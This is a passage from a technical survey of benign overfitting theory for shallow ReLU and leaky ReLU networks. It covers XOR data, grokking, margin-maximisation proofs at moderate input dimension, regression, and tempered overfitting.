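which is positive for $\pm u$ and negative for $\pm v$. For the 2023 data, a linear function was enough. For XOR data, the network needs the corner of the ReLU.

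### The threshold stays where it was

Theorem 3.2 of Meng and colleagues shows that gradient descent finds such filters. After a number of steps of order $nm/(\eta\varepsilon\sigma_p^2 d)$, with high probability:

- The training loss is at most $\varepsilon$.
- If $n\|\mu\|^4 \ge C_1\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at most $p + \exp\!\big(-C_2\,n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma_p^4 d)\big)$.
- If $n\|\mu\|^4 \le C_3\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at least $p + C_4$, where $C_4$ is a positive constant.

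The bounds have the same form as those of Kou and colleagues, with an unspecified constant in place of 0.1, and the dimension requirements are the same up to logarithmic factors. So, up to constants, the network needs no more examples to learn the XOR rule, which no linear model can predict, than logistic regression needs to learn a linear rule.

The threshold stays the same because the filters still learn the signal at a rate proportional to $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. A positive filter that initially responds positively to $u$ is active on the signal patches that equal $u$. Most of these have the label $+1$, so training increases the filter's response. A positive filter that initially points away from $u$ is active on $-u$, which also has the true label $+1$, so it becomes a detector of $-u$. In the 2023 model, training would turn it toward $u$ instead. The random initial weights therefore divide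 the positive filters into detectors of $u$ and detectors of $-u$, in roughly equal numbers. A negative filter can't learn either one, because training reduces its response to whichever activates it, and the response stays close to zero.

The constants are probably worse than in the 2023 model. Each filter learns its signal from about a quarter of the examples instead of half, and only half of the filters of the right sign respond to a given signal. By this rough count, the signal contributes a quarter as much to the output, so the signal vector would have to be twice as long to compensate.

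Meng and colleagues also compare their network with kernel methods, which include networks in the lazy regime. Kernel methods need many more than $d^2$ examples to learn a related problem, in which the label is the product of two coordinates of a vector of $d$ random signs. If $\|\mu\| = \sigma_p = 1$, the network's threshold suggests that somewhat more than $d$ examples are enough. They call this comparison informal because the data models differ. Their theorem also doesn't cover this case, because it requires $d$ to be larger than about $n^2$, and here $n$ exceeds $d$.

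### When the two classes look almost alike

If $a$ is much longer than $b$, the signals $a+b$ and $a-b$ are nearly parallel. The angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2}{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2}$$

Theorem 3.2 requires $\cos\theta < 1/2$, so $a$ can be at most about 1.7 times as long as $b$.

The restriction comes from interference between the classes. When training reduces a positive filter's response to $v$, it also reduces the response to $u$, by $\cos\theta$ times as much. The examples that contain $u$ must outweigh this reduction. Each example contributes to the filter updates in proportion to its $g_i$, and the proof shows that no $g_i$ is more than about twice as large as another. In the worst case, the examples that contain $u$ outweigh the reduction only if $2\cos\theta < 1$.

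For larger values of $\cos\theta$, Meng and colleagues need much tighter control of the $g$'s, which they get from a technique called "virtual sequence comparison". They give each example a virtual margin $A_i$, which starts at zero and follows the rule

$$A_i \leftarrow A_i + \frac{\eta}{nm^2}\,|S_i|\,\|\xi_i\|^2\,\tilde g_i, \qquad \tilde g_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{A_i}}$$

where $|S_i|$ is the number of filters that match the example's label and are active on its noise patch at the start. The virtual margin is roughly what the real margin would be if the network did nothing except memorise that one noise patch.

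They show that the real $g_i$ and the virtual $\tilde g_i$ differ by a factor of at most $1+\tilde O(n/d)$ throughout training. The real $g_i$ all influence one another through the trained weights, but the virtual ones don't depend on those weights and therefore average out like independent random numbers. The total pull of a large group of examples is thus proportional to the size of the group, with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt n$. The examples with $u$ now outweigh those with $v$ as long as $1-\cos\theta$ is larger than about $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring logarithmic factors, this allows $\cos\theta = 0.99$, an angle of 8 degrees. The vector $b$, which distinguishes the classes, is then only 7% as long as $a$.

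The resulting theorem is weaker than Theorem 3.2 in other respects. Up to logarithms, it establishes benign overfitting when $\|\mu\|^4(1-\cos\theta)^2$ is at least of order $m^2\sigma_p^4 d$, and harmful overfitting when $\|\mu\|^4$ is at most of order $m\sigma_p^4 d$. With ten filters and $\cos\theta = 0.9$, the two thresholds on $\|\mu\|^4$ differ by a factor of 1,000, which is a factor of 5.6 in the signal length $\|\mu\|$.

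Neither condition contains $n$, so more examples don't help. This is because the theorem fixes the initial weights at about $\sigma_0 = nm/(\sigma_p d)$, which is $m\sqrt n$ times the largest value that Theorem 3.2 allows. At that size, the random initial weights produce most of a filter's response to fresh noise, which is about $\sigma_p\sigma_0\sqrt d = nm/\sqrt d$. The learned signal is also proportional to $n$, so $n$ cancels when the two are compared.

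The theorem also requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^3m^3\|\mu\|^2/\sigma_p^2$. This requirement and the condition for benign overfitting together imply at least $n^6m^8$ dimensions, or $10^{20}$ for 100 examples and ten filters. Meng and colleagues leave open whether a single condition could cover all angles.

### The XOR simulations

Their simulations use $\cos\theta = 0.8$, $p = 0.1$, $\sigma_p = 1$ and 40 filters of each sign. They train each network for 200 steps of full-batch gradient descent and test it on 1,000 new inputs. One grid fixes $d = 200$ and varies the number of examples from 4 to 598 and the signal length from about 2 to 7. Another fixes $n = 80$ and varies the dimension from 10 to 406 and the signal length from about 1 to 3.5.

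If the threshold formula is right, networks with the same accuracy should lie on straight lines when $n$ is plotted against $\sigma_p^4 d/\|\mu\|^4$, and when $d$ is plotted against $n\|\mu\|^4/\sigma_p^4$. In the heatmaps, the boundaries at 70% and 80% accuracy are close to straight (the best possible accuracy is 90%). This tests the formula better than the simulations of Kou and colleagues, who never varied $n$. The angle is outside the range of Theorem 3.2, but the initial weights are about as small as that theorem requires. The results suggest that the original threshold also holds for larger values of $\cos\theta$, and that the missing $n$ is due to the large initial weights.

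With the published learning rate of 0.001, 80 examples and 200 dimensions, however, memorisation would raise an example's margin by only about 0.003 in 200 steps, while the untrained network's random output is already about 0.02. Such a network could neither fit the wrong labels nor predict well, so the code probably scaled the updates differently from the paper's formulas. The heatmaps show only test accuracy, so it is unclear how closely the networks fitted their training labels.

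### Fitting first and generalising later

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies an XOR problem in which signal and noise share a vector. Inputs with the true label $+1$ come from two Gaussian clusters centred at $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$, and inputs with the true label $-1$ come from clusters centred at $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$. The vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular and have the same length $\|\mu\|$, and the noise has $\sigma_p = 1$. The network is a fully connected two-layer ReLU network with a fixed second layer.

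They prove that the following happens with high probability:

1. After a single step of gradient descent, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones. Its error on the true labels of new inputs is close to 50%.
2. From step $Cn^{0.01}$ to step $\sqrt n$, it still fits every training label, but its error on true labels is now at most $\exp(-c\,n^{0.99}\|\mu\|^4/d)$ for some constant $c$.

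Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and predicting new data well. Researchers first observed it in transformers trained on arithmetic problems.

The first step produces a linear classifier. The initial weights are so small that, after one step, each neuron is essentially a weighted sum of the training inputs that activated it. Positive and negative neurons then combine through $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z) = z$, and for a wide network the output is approximately

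$$f(x) \approx \frac{\eta}{8n}\Big\langle \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,\; x\Big\rangle$$

This function fits the training data because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product with $x_i$ is mostly $y_i\|x_i\|^2$. But the contributions of the clusters at $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ nearly cancel in the sum, because both have the label $+1$. The remainder depends on which cluster happened to supply more training examples. The network correctly classifies nearly all new inputs from one cluster and misclassifies nearly all from the opposite cluster.

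Over the next steps, the neurons specialise much as the filters do for separate patches. The responses of positive neurons to $\mu_1$ or $-\mu_1$ grow in proportion to the number of steps, and those of negative neurons grow far more slowly. There was no such delay in the earlier benign overfitting theorems because the best classifier there is linear, so a network that behaves like a linear classifier after one step can already predict well.

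### Much stronger conditions

Apart from a low noise rate, a wide enough network and small initial weights and steps, the theorem of Xu and colleagues needs

$$\|\mu\|^2 \ge C\,n^{0.51}\sqrt d \qquad\text{and}\qquad d \ge C\,n^2\|\mu\|^2$$

Together, these conditions imply that $d$ is at least of order $n^{5.02}$. For 100 examples and $C = 1$, this lower bound is about $10^{10}$ dimensions, compared with $10^4$ for the separate-patch theorem, ignoring logarithmic factors. The signal must also be about $\sqrt n$ times as long as at the 2023 threshold.

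| | Meng and colleagues, $\cos\theta<1/2$ | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and noise | separate patches | added together |
| Dimension at least | $n^2$ and $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma_p^2$ | $n^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, which implies $n^{5.02}$ |
| Benign when $\lVert\mu\rVert^4$ exceeds | $\sigma_p^4d/n$ | $n^{1.02}d$ |
| Result for weak signals | test error at least $p+C_4$ | none |
| Training covered | until the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ | steps 1 to $\sqrt n$ |

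The two theorems describe different stages of training. Xu and colleagues require a learning rate of at most $1/(Cnd)$, at which each step raises a training margin by at most about $1/(4n^2)$. With 100 examples, the theorem covers ten steps, after which the margins are at most about 0.00025. The network interpolates, but the training loss has barely moved from its initial value of $\log 2$. The proof relies on this because it requires all the $g$'s to be almost equal. Meng and colleagues cover a network that has reached a small training loss, and their theorem doesn't show whether it first went through a period of chance-level accuracy.

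The theorem allows a very short delay before generalisation, since $n^{0.01}$ is only 1.15 for a million examples. Experiments show longer delays. Xu and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 200 examples with 40,000 dimensions, a signal of length 35 and 5% wrong labels. In a plot of the plane containing the cluster centres, the decision boundary matches that of a linear classifier after one step and the XOR pattern by step 15. The theorem would require more than $10^{11}$ dimensions for 200 examples.

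In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) used a similar XOR problem with correct labels, 400 examples and 80,000 dimensions. With PyTorch's default initial weights, a network of 2,048 neurons fitted its training data by the fifth pass and began to generalise around the 80th. They then trained a network with only three neurons, one fewer than perfect accuracy requires. They prove that a network this small can't exceed 75% accuracy, but theirs reached about that level and found three of the four signal directions. When they used its weights to preprocess the inputs for a larger network, the delay between fitting and generalising disappeared. This supports the explanation that the delay is the time the network needs to find the signal directions.

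A stronger signal can reverse the order, so that the network learns the rule before it memorises the wrong training labels. In *Random Feature Amplification* (2022), Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett studied noisy XOR clusters whose centres are farther from the origin relative to the noise. If training stops early, their network predicts the true labels of new inputs almost perfectly but still disagrees with most of the wrong training labels.

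### Longer training and overlapping classes

It is not known what happens to a plain ReLU network after step $\sqrt n$. For the leaky ReLU, the theorem of Frei, Vardi and colleagues suggests that a network trained by gradient flow on the XOR clusters of Xu and colleagues would end up with a linear decision boundary and a test accuracy of 50%, however well it predicted earlier in training. The theorem places no condition on how the labels relate to the inputs, and the clusters satisfy its requirement of nearly perpendicular inputs when $n$ is large. The proof doesn't carry over to the plain ReLU, whose neurons can output zero on some examples.

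Both XOR theorems also assume well-separated signals, whereas real classes often overlap. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) drops this assumption. Its inputs are purely Gaussian, and the label depends on the signs of the first two coordinates, so many inputs lie very close to the boundary between the classes. A two-layer ReLU network still learns the rule from a number of examples proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors, and reliably classifies inputs that aren't close to the boundary. But the network is trained on fresh examples at every step and has no fixed training set to overfit, so it remains unproved whether overfitting can be benign when XOR classes overlap in this way.

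## Input dimension proportional to the sample size

Condition 4.1 of the 2023 theorem requires the input dimension $d$ to be at least about $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and so do most of the results that followed it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so for inputs of that size such a theorem covers training sets of at most 55 images, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If $d$ only had to exceed $n$, the limit would be about 3,000.

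Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, proved a benign overfitting theorem that needs the input dimension $d$ to be only a constant multiple of the sample size $n$. However, it requires a stronger signal than the 2023 theorem allows.

### Where the $n^2$ comes from

The older requirement is easiest to see in a result by Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*. They train a two-layer leaky ReLU network, whose activation has slope $\alpha$ for negative inputs, by gradient flow on the logistic loss. The weights of such a network converge in direction to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for

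$$\min_W \|W\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(W,x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The KKT conditions are first-order conditions that a solution of a constrained optimization problem normally has to meet, but other points can meet them too.

If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the decision boundary becomes linear, as in the group's 2022 theorem on leaky ReLU networks. Frei and colleagues show that the network has the same boundary as a linear classifier with weights $\sum_i s_i y_i x_i$, where every $s_i$ is positive and the largest is at most about $1/\alpha^2$ times the smallest. The trained network therefore acts like a nearly uniform average of the training examples, in which flipped examples can't outweigh the far more numerous correct ones. This gives an explicit limit on the noise rate, $p \le 0.49\,\alpha^2$, which is 12% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.005% for $\alpha = 0.01$,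 a common default in software.

"Nearly perpendicular" means that the squared length of every input exceeds a multiple of $n$ times the largest inner product between two inputs. For Gaussian noise, this again requires $d$ to exceed a multiple of $n^2$. The condition guards against the same worst case as the proof of Kou and colleagues, in which the effects of all the overlaps with one example add up rather than cancel.

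The proof needs $n^2$ dimensions only to show that the trained network resembles an average of the examples. Such an average can overfit benignly with fewer dimensions because, as in linear regression, the memorised noise mostly cancels on a new input once $d$ is much larger than $n$.

Frei and colleagues apply this to two kinds of data. The first is a fixed number of nearly perpendicular clusters, for which the bound on the excess error has the same exponent as in the 2023 theorem, $n\|\mu\|^4/d$ up to a constant. In the second, the inputs are Gaussian, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate, which has variance $d^\rho$ with $\rho$ between 1/2 and 1. Some inputs then lie very close to the class boundary, and the bound falls only like $d^{1/2-\rho}$, up to logarithms. For $\rho = 0.75$ and 100 examples, the theorem requires about $10^8$ dimensions, at which the bound is around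 1%.

### Hinge loss and approximate margin maximisation

Karhadkar and colleagues use inputs of the form $x = \hat y\mu + \xi$, where the Gaussian noise $\xi$ is exactly perpendicular to $\mu$. Exactly $k$ of the $n$ training labels are wrong, so $k/n$ plays the part of the noise rate $p$. A perfect classifier of the true labels exists however short $\mu$ is. The paper describes signal strength by the share $s$ of an input's squared length that belongs to the signal, so

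$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

which is close to $s$ for weak signals.

The network is a fully connected two-layer leaky ReLU network with a fixed second layer. Gradient descent minimises the hinge loss, which for an example with margin $z$ is

$$\ell(z) = \max\{0,\,1-z\}$$

With the hinge loss, an example contributes to the weight updates with constant strength while its margin is below 1, and contributes nothing once its margin reaches 1. When every margin is at least 1, the loss is zero and training stops. With the logistic loss, the margins keep growing forever.

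The proof does not follow individual neurons through training. It uses only two properties of the final weights. Let $w^*$ be the maximum-margin linear classifier (the shortest one whose training margins are all at least 1). A training algorithm is approximately margin maximising with factor $M$ if, on every dataset that a linear classifier can fit, it returns weights $W$ such that

1. every training margin is at least 1, and
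2. $\|W\| \le M\,\|w^*\|$.

Theorem 3.1 shows that gradient descent has this property with $M = C/(\alpha\sqrt m)$, where $m$ is the number of neurons of each sign. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ is natural because this network sums its neurons without dividing by $m$, so it could imitate $w^*$ with weights of total length about $\|w^*\|/\sqrt m$. The theorem assumes small initial weights and a small learning rate $\eta$, and training stops after at most $C\|w^*\|^2/(\eta\alpha^2 m)$ steps.

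The proof adapts the classic convergence argument for the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers. Count one update each time an example with a margin below 1 takes part in a step. An update increases the squared length of the weights by at most $4\eta$. It also increases their alignment with $w^*$, which is the sum of $\langle w, w^*\rangle$ over the positive neurons minus the same sum over the negative ones, by at least $2\eta m\alpha$. After $U$ updates, ignoring the initial weights, the alignment is at least $2\eta m\alpha U$ and the length is at most $2\sqrt{\eta U}$. But the alignment can't exceed $\sqrt{2m}\,\|w^*\|$ times the length, so

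$$2\eta m\alpha U \le \sqrt{2m}\,\|w^*\|\cdot 2\sqrt{\eta U}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad U \le \frac{2\|w^*\|^2}{\eta\,\alpha^2 m}$$

The limit on $U$ also limits the length of the final weights. The argument fails for a plain ReLU, because with $\alpha = 0$ an update need not increase the alignment.

### The argument for a linear classifier

Karhadkar and colleagues explain the rest of the proof with a linear classifier, where the same ideas are easier to follow. Measure lengths in units of the typical noise length, so that $\|\mu\| = \text{SNR}$, and write

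$$w = a\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + z, \qquad z \perp \mu$$

On a new input, the signal moves the classifier's output by $a$ towards the true label, and the noise moves it by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\|z\|/\sqrt d$. The classifier is reliable if $a\sqrt d/\|z\|$ is large.

**Well-conditioned noise.** If $d$ is at least a constant times $n$, then with high probability every combination $\sum_i c_i\xi_i$ of the training noise vectors has length between $C_1\|c\|$ and $C_2\|c\|$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants. For Gaussian noise, the constants are roughly $1-\sqrt{n/d}$ and $1+\sqrt{n/d}$, or 0.68 and 1.32 when $d = 10n$. Training could still produce coefficients that make all the overlaps work against one example, but no choice of coefficients can do this to most examples at once, which avoids the worst case behind the $n^2$ requirement.

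It also determines how long $z$ must be to memorise examples. The shortest $z$ that changes the output on $k$ examples by 1 through their noise alone has squared length about $k$.

**A short interpolator.** There are two simple ways to fit all the labels:

- Ignore the signal and memorise every example. Then $a = 0$ and $\|w\|^2 \approx n$.
- Learn the signal with $a = 1$, which gives correct examples a margin of 1 and flipped ones a margin of −1. Then memorise the flipped examples by adding 2 to each of their margins. This costs $\|w\|^2 \approx 1/\text{SNR}^2 + 4k$.

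With 1,000 examples, 50 of them flipped, and noise vectors scaled to length 1, a classifier that memorises every example has a squared norm of about 1,000. One that learns the signal has a squared norm of about 210 when $\text{SNR}^2 = 0.1$, but over 10,000 when $\text{SNR}^2 = 0.0001$. In each case, the norm of the maximum-margin classifier $w^*$ is no larger than the smaller of the two classifiers' norms.

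**Fitting the labels with short weights.** Now take any classifier that fits all the labels and is at most $M$ times as long as $w^*$. Suppose its response to the signal were below 1/2. Each of the $n-k$ correct examples would then need at least 1/2 from its noise, so $\|z\|^2$ would have to be of order $n$. If the signal is strong and $k$ is small compared with $n/M^2$, this is longer than the classifier is allowed to be. So $a$ is at least 1/2. For $\text{SNR}^2 \ge 1/k$, the limit on its length also gives $\|z\|^2 \le CM^2k$, and therefore

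$$\frac{a\sqrt d}{\|z\|} \ge \frac{c}{M}\sqrt{\frac dk}$$

The flipped examples prevent this ratio from being much larger. The noise in each must contribute at least $1+a$ to overcome the signal, so a classifier that responds more strongly to the signal must also memorise these examples more strongly. Therefore $\|z\|^2$ is at least of order $ka^2$, and the ratio is at most of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

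For the network, the proof replaces $a$ with the weaker of the network's responses to $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and it replaces $\|z\|$ with the combined length of the noise parts of all the neurons.

### The theorems for the network

All of these theorems assume that the input dimension $d$ is at least a constant times the sample size $n$. In each, the network fits every training label, and the theorem bounds the probability $e$ that the network mispredicts the true label of a new input.

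- **Theorem 3.2**, combined with Theorem 3.1: if $\text{SNR}^2 \ge C/k$ and $k \le c\,\alpha^2 n$, then $e \le \exp(-c\,\alpha^2 d/k)$.
- **Theorem 3.3**: if $k$ is at least a constant times $1/\alpha$ but at most a small fraction of $n$, then $e \ge \exp(-C d/(\alpha k))$, whatever the signal strength.
- **Theorem 3.4**: if $\text{SNR}^2 \le c\,\alpha^3/d$, then $e \ge 1/8$.

Theorem 3.2 also holds for any other approximately margin-maximising algorithm, with $\alpha^2$ replaced by $1/(1+mM^2)$.

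The exponent $d/k$ matches the rough calculation for strong signals from the discussion of Condition 4.1, in which memorising $pn$ flipped examples left a relative disturbance of $\sqrt{pn/d}$. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong and $d$ is a fixed multiple of $n$, then $d/k$ is constant, and by Theorem 3.3 the error can't approach zero. Benign overfitting in the strict sense therefore needs $d$ to grow faster than $n$, or the share of wrong labels to shrink. The improvement is still large, because $d = n\log n$ is enough for the bound to fall like a power of $1/n$.

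All the conditions become harder to meet as the leak shrinks. At $\alpha = 0.01$, Theorem 3.2 allows at most about one wrong label in 10,000, even if the constant $c$ is 1.

### A plain ReLU can ignore the wrong labels

*Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* proves that a plain ReLU network trained with the hinge loss fits all the correct labels and none of the flipped ones when the signal is strong, with $\text{SNR}^2$ between about $1/n$ and $1/k$. The network outputs exactly zero on every flipped example, so each keeps a hinge loss of 1.

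An example whose true label is −1 may have the training label +1. Its own updates raise the positive neurons' responses to it, each by an amount proportional to its squared length, which is about 1. The correctly labelled examples turn the same neurons towards $\mu$. Because the mislabelled example contains $-\mu$, each of their updates lowers the responses to it by about $\text{SNR}^2$. With around $n$ correctly labelled examples, the total reduction is about $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. If this is well above 1, the responses turn negative, and the neurons become inactive on the mislabelled example, which can then no longer influence them. A leaky ReLU never has a slope of zero, so the example continues to influence the neurons until the network fits it.

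This can't happen in the same way when signal and noise are in separate patches, because a neuron can stay active on the noise patch even if its response to the signal patch is negative. Han and colleagues found that the network in that model eventually fits the flipped examples too.

For weaker signals, the ReLU network does fit every label. The proof has to show that each flipped example keeps at least one "carrier", a neuron with the right sign that remains active on it. To do this, it counts how many updates each neuron receives from correct and from flipped examples. The balance argument of Kou and colleagues doesn't work here because the hinge loss has slope 1 for some examples and 0 for others, so no constant bounds the ratio between slopes. Early in training, the correct examples come close to zero loss. After that, they stop and restart contributing updates as their margins cross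 1, while the network either fits the flipped examples or drops them.

The bound on the test error is $\exp(-c\,d\,\text{SNR}^4)$. Its exponent lacks the factor $n$ found in the 2023 bound, so this theorem establishes benign overfitting only when $\text{SNR}^2$ is above about $1/\sqrt d$. The result on harmful overfitting, where the network misclassifies at least one in eight new inputs, applies when $\text{SNR}^2$ is below about $1/\sqrt{nd}$.

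### Which signal strengths the theorems cover

The table gives the ranges of $\text{SNR}^2$ without constants, logarithms and powers of $\alpha$.

| | Network and loss | Dimension at least | Harmful overfitting | Benign overfitting | Wrong labels not fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues | ReLU on separate patches, logistic | $n^2$ | $1/d$ to $1/\sqrt{nd}$ | $1/\sqrt{nd}$ to $1/n$ | – |
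| *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* | ReLU, hinge | $n^2$ | below $1/\sqrt{nd}$ | $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/n$ | $1/n$ to $1/k$ |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | leaky ReLU, hinge | $n$ | below $1/d$ | above $1/k$ | – |

Since $k$ is smaller than $n$, $1/k$ is larger than $1/n$, so the benign overfitting result for the smaller dimension assumes a stronger signal. The signal ranges covered by Kou and colleagues and by Karhadkar and colleagues don't overlap. In the running example, with $n = 100$, $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma_p = 1$ and 10 wrong labels, the 2023 theorem covers signals of length 3 to 100. The leaky ReLU theorems prove harmful overfitting below length 1 and benign overfitting above about 316.

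The leaky ReLU theorems do not determine the outcome between $1/d$ and $1/k$. Signal lengths in this range span a factor of $\sqrt{d/k}$, which is 316 in the running example and 10 if $d$ is 1,000.

The upper part of the gap looks easy to close, at least for linear classifiers. For constant $M$, the argument that $a$ is at least 1/2 works whenever $\text{SNR}^2$ is above a multiple of $1/n$. When $\text{SNR}^2$ is between $1/n$ and $1/k$, the penalty for learning the signal is mostly $1/\text{SNR}^2$, and the same steps give an error of at most $\exp(-c\,d\,\text{SNR}^2)$.

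When $\text{SNR}^2$ is below $1/n$, approximate margin maximisation doesn't determine whether a classifier generalises. A classifier that memorises every example and ignores the signal has $\|w\|^2 \approx n$, which is within a constant factor of the minimum, but it does no better than chance on new inputs. Doubling its noise part and adding a multiple of $\mu$ with length $\sqrt n$ gives a second classifier, which still fits every label because its response to the signal is only $\sqrt n\cdot\text{SNR}$, which is below 1. The second classifier is longer by only a constant factor, but on new inputs the signal outweighs the noise by a factor of about $\text{SNR}\sqrt d/2$, which is large when $\text{SNR}^2$ is far above $1/d$. Both classifiers approximately maximise the margin, so a proof for this range has to use more specific facts about gradient descent.

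The exact maximum-margin classifier suggests what the answer might be. If the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular, minimising $\|w\|^2$ gives a signal response of

$$a = \frac{n-2k}{n + 1/\text{SNR}^2}$$

For $\text{SNR}^2$ far below $1/n$, this is about $(1-2p)\,n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$, and the squared ratio of signal to noise on a new input is about $(1-2p)^2\,n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4$, the quantity in the 2023 theorem. For $\text{SNR}^2$ far above $1/n$, the response levels off at $1-2p$, and the squared ratio becomes

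$$\frac{(1-2p)^2}{4p(1-p)}\cdot\frac dn$$

which for small $p$ is about $d/(4k)$. The two theorems therefore seem to describe opposite ends of the same curve, with the change from harmful to benign overfitting near $1/\sqrt{nd}$. For linear classifiers with $d$ much larger than $n^2$, the error formula of Hashimoto and colleagues contains both limits, as the terms $d/(n\|\mu\|^4)$ and $pn/d$. For networks with $d$ between $n$ and $n^2$, the location of the threshold remains unproved.

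### Strong signals with correct labels, and bias terms

A strong signal makes the inputs overlap even in very high dimension, because they all contain $\mu$ or $-\mu$. Hashimoto (2025), in *Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent*, analysed this case for leaky ReLU networks trained on correct labels with the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$. The weights converge in direction to a network with a linear decision boundary. For strong signals and noise with $\sigma_p = 1$, this network's error is at most $\exp(-c\|\mu\|^2)$. The conditions for strong signals together imply that $d$ is at least of order $n^{2.6}$, so the result allows overlapping inputs but doesn't cover $d$ proportional to $n$. Hashimoto conjectures that wrong labels would change the limiting direction considerably when the signal is strong.

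Most of these results also leave out the bias term, the constant $b$ in a linear rule $\langle w,x\rangle + b$, although practical models nearly always have one. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, added it to the theory of Hashimoto and colleagues. A bias is equivalent to an extra coordinate that equals 1 in every input, so the noise vectors share a small component and are further from perpendicular. The extended theory therefore requires the total variance of the noise (which is $d$ when $\sigma_p = 1$) to be at least of order $n^2/p$, and more if the noise has heavy tails. When the noise has equal variance in every direction, the theory without a bias already requires at least $n^3$ dimensions for the broad class of noise distributions it covers. The bias then adds no further requirement, and the signal threshold doesn't change. When the variance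 is concentrated in fewer directions, the extra condition can be the strictest, although Kondo notes it may be an artefact of the proof.

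## Regression, and inputs of fixed dimension

The benign overfitting theorems for networks so far concern classification, with inputs that have more dimensions than there are training examples. Benign overfitting is harder to prove for regression, where the labels are numbers, and harder still when the input dimension stays fixed while the training set grows.

### Why numbers are harder to predict than classes

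A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right. In the worked example for the 2023 theorem, with a signal of length 30, the network is almost always right, although its output on a new input is only about 0.09 in size. Regression treats the labels +1 and −1 as numbers, so the size of the output matters too. An output of 0.09 misses a target of 1 by 0.91, which gives a squared error of about 0.83. This is only slightly better than the error of 1 for a network that always outputs zero.

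The network's output on new inputs is too small because it fitted the training labels mostly by memorising noise that new inputs don't contain. In regression, the part of the network that carries over to new inputs must have the right size as well as the right sign. Memorised noise also adds to the squared error on every new input, whereas in classification it causes an error only when it flips the sign of the output.

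The classification proofs don't transfer easily to regression either. They mostly need lower bounds on the output, because a margin above 1 is as good as a margin of 1, but a regression model has to fit each training label exactly. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024) remark in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that the margin-based techniques don't seem to carry over.

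### Why a fixed dimension is harder

In the 2023 proof, the network fits each training example's noise along a separate direction. At most $d$ nonzero vectors can be perpendicular to one another in $d$ dimensions, so the noise directions of 1,000 examples in three dimensions must overlap. Fitting one example's noise then changes the network's output on nearly all the others.

The remaining option is to make each correction change the output only very close to one training example. The examples get closer together as $n$ grows, so the corrections have to become narrower. Kernel machines with a fixed kernel don't achieve this. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) cites earlier work proving that minimum-norm kernel interpolation can't approach the optimal error in any fixed dimension.

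### Tempered overfitting

Overfitting that isn't benign can still leave a useful classifier. Let $e$ again be the probability that an interpolating network mispredicts the true label of a new input. Overfitting is benign if $e$ approaches 0 as the training set grows, and catastrophic if it approaches 1/2, the error of guessing. It is tempered if $e$ approaches a value in between, which usually rises with the noise rate $p$. Mallinar and colleagues coined the term "tempered" in 2022. The nearest-neighbour rule is a standard example, because its $e$ approaches $p$.

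Kornowski and colleagues study one of the simplest problems in which this can happen. Every true label is +1, so the best classifier always outputs +1, but a share $p$ of the training labels are randomly flipped to −1. The network is a fully connected two-layer ReLU network with bias terms, and gradient flow on the logistic loss again leads to a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem.

**One dimension.** If the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and $n$ is large, every KKT point satisfies

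$$c\,p^5 \le e \le C\sqrt p$$

The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring examples all labelled −1, which occur with frequency about $p^5$. Within each run, the network must be negative on a whole segment between two examples. For the upper bound, about $pn$ pairs of neighbours have different labels, so the KKT networks that fit the data have a VC dimension of order $pn$, and the classical VC guarantee gives an error of order $\sqrt{pn/n} = \sqrt p$.

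With both constants set to 1 and $p = 0.1$, these bounds only place $e$ between 0.00001 and 0.32. Kornowski and colleagues prove that $e$ is proportional to $p$ if the weights reach a local minimum of the margin problem, and not just a KKT point. Around an isolated wrong label, the network's output rises linearly from −1 at that example to +1 at the next one. It crosses zero halfway between them, where the nearest-neighbour prediction also changes.

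**High dimension.** For inputs on the unit sphere, the overfitting is benign when $d$ is at least of order $n^2$, up to logarithms. The theorem also assumes that $p$ is below a constant and that the squared length of the weights is within a factor of order $1/\sqrt p$ of the minimum. The proof compares two ways of fitting the labels, much like the short-interpolator argument of Karhadkar and colleagues. A network with small biases must memorise every example, which takes a squared length of order $n$. A network with a large positive bias fits the +1 labels with little added length and memorises only the wrong labels, which takes a squared length of order $pn$. For small $p$, a nearly shortest network must therefore have a large positive bias, and this bias determines its predictions on new inputs.

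A second theorem covers every KKT point, but it assumes that the output weights are fixed, that $p$ is at most of order $1/m^2$, and that $d$ is at least of order $m^4n^4$.

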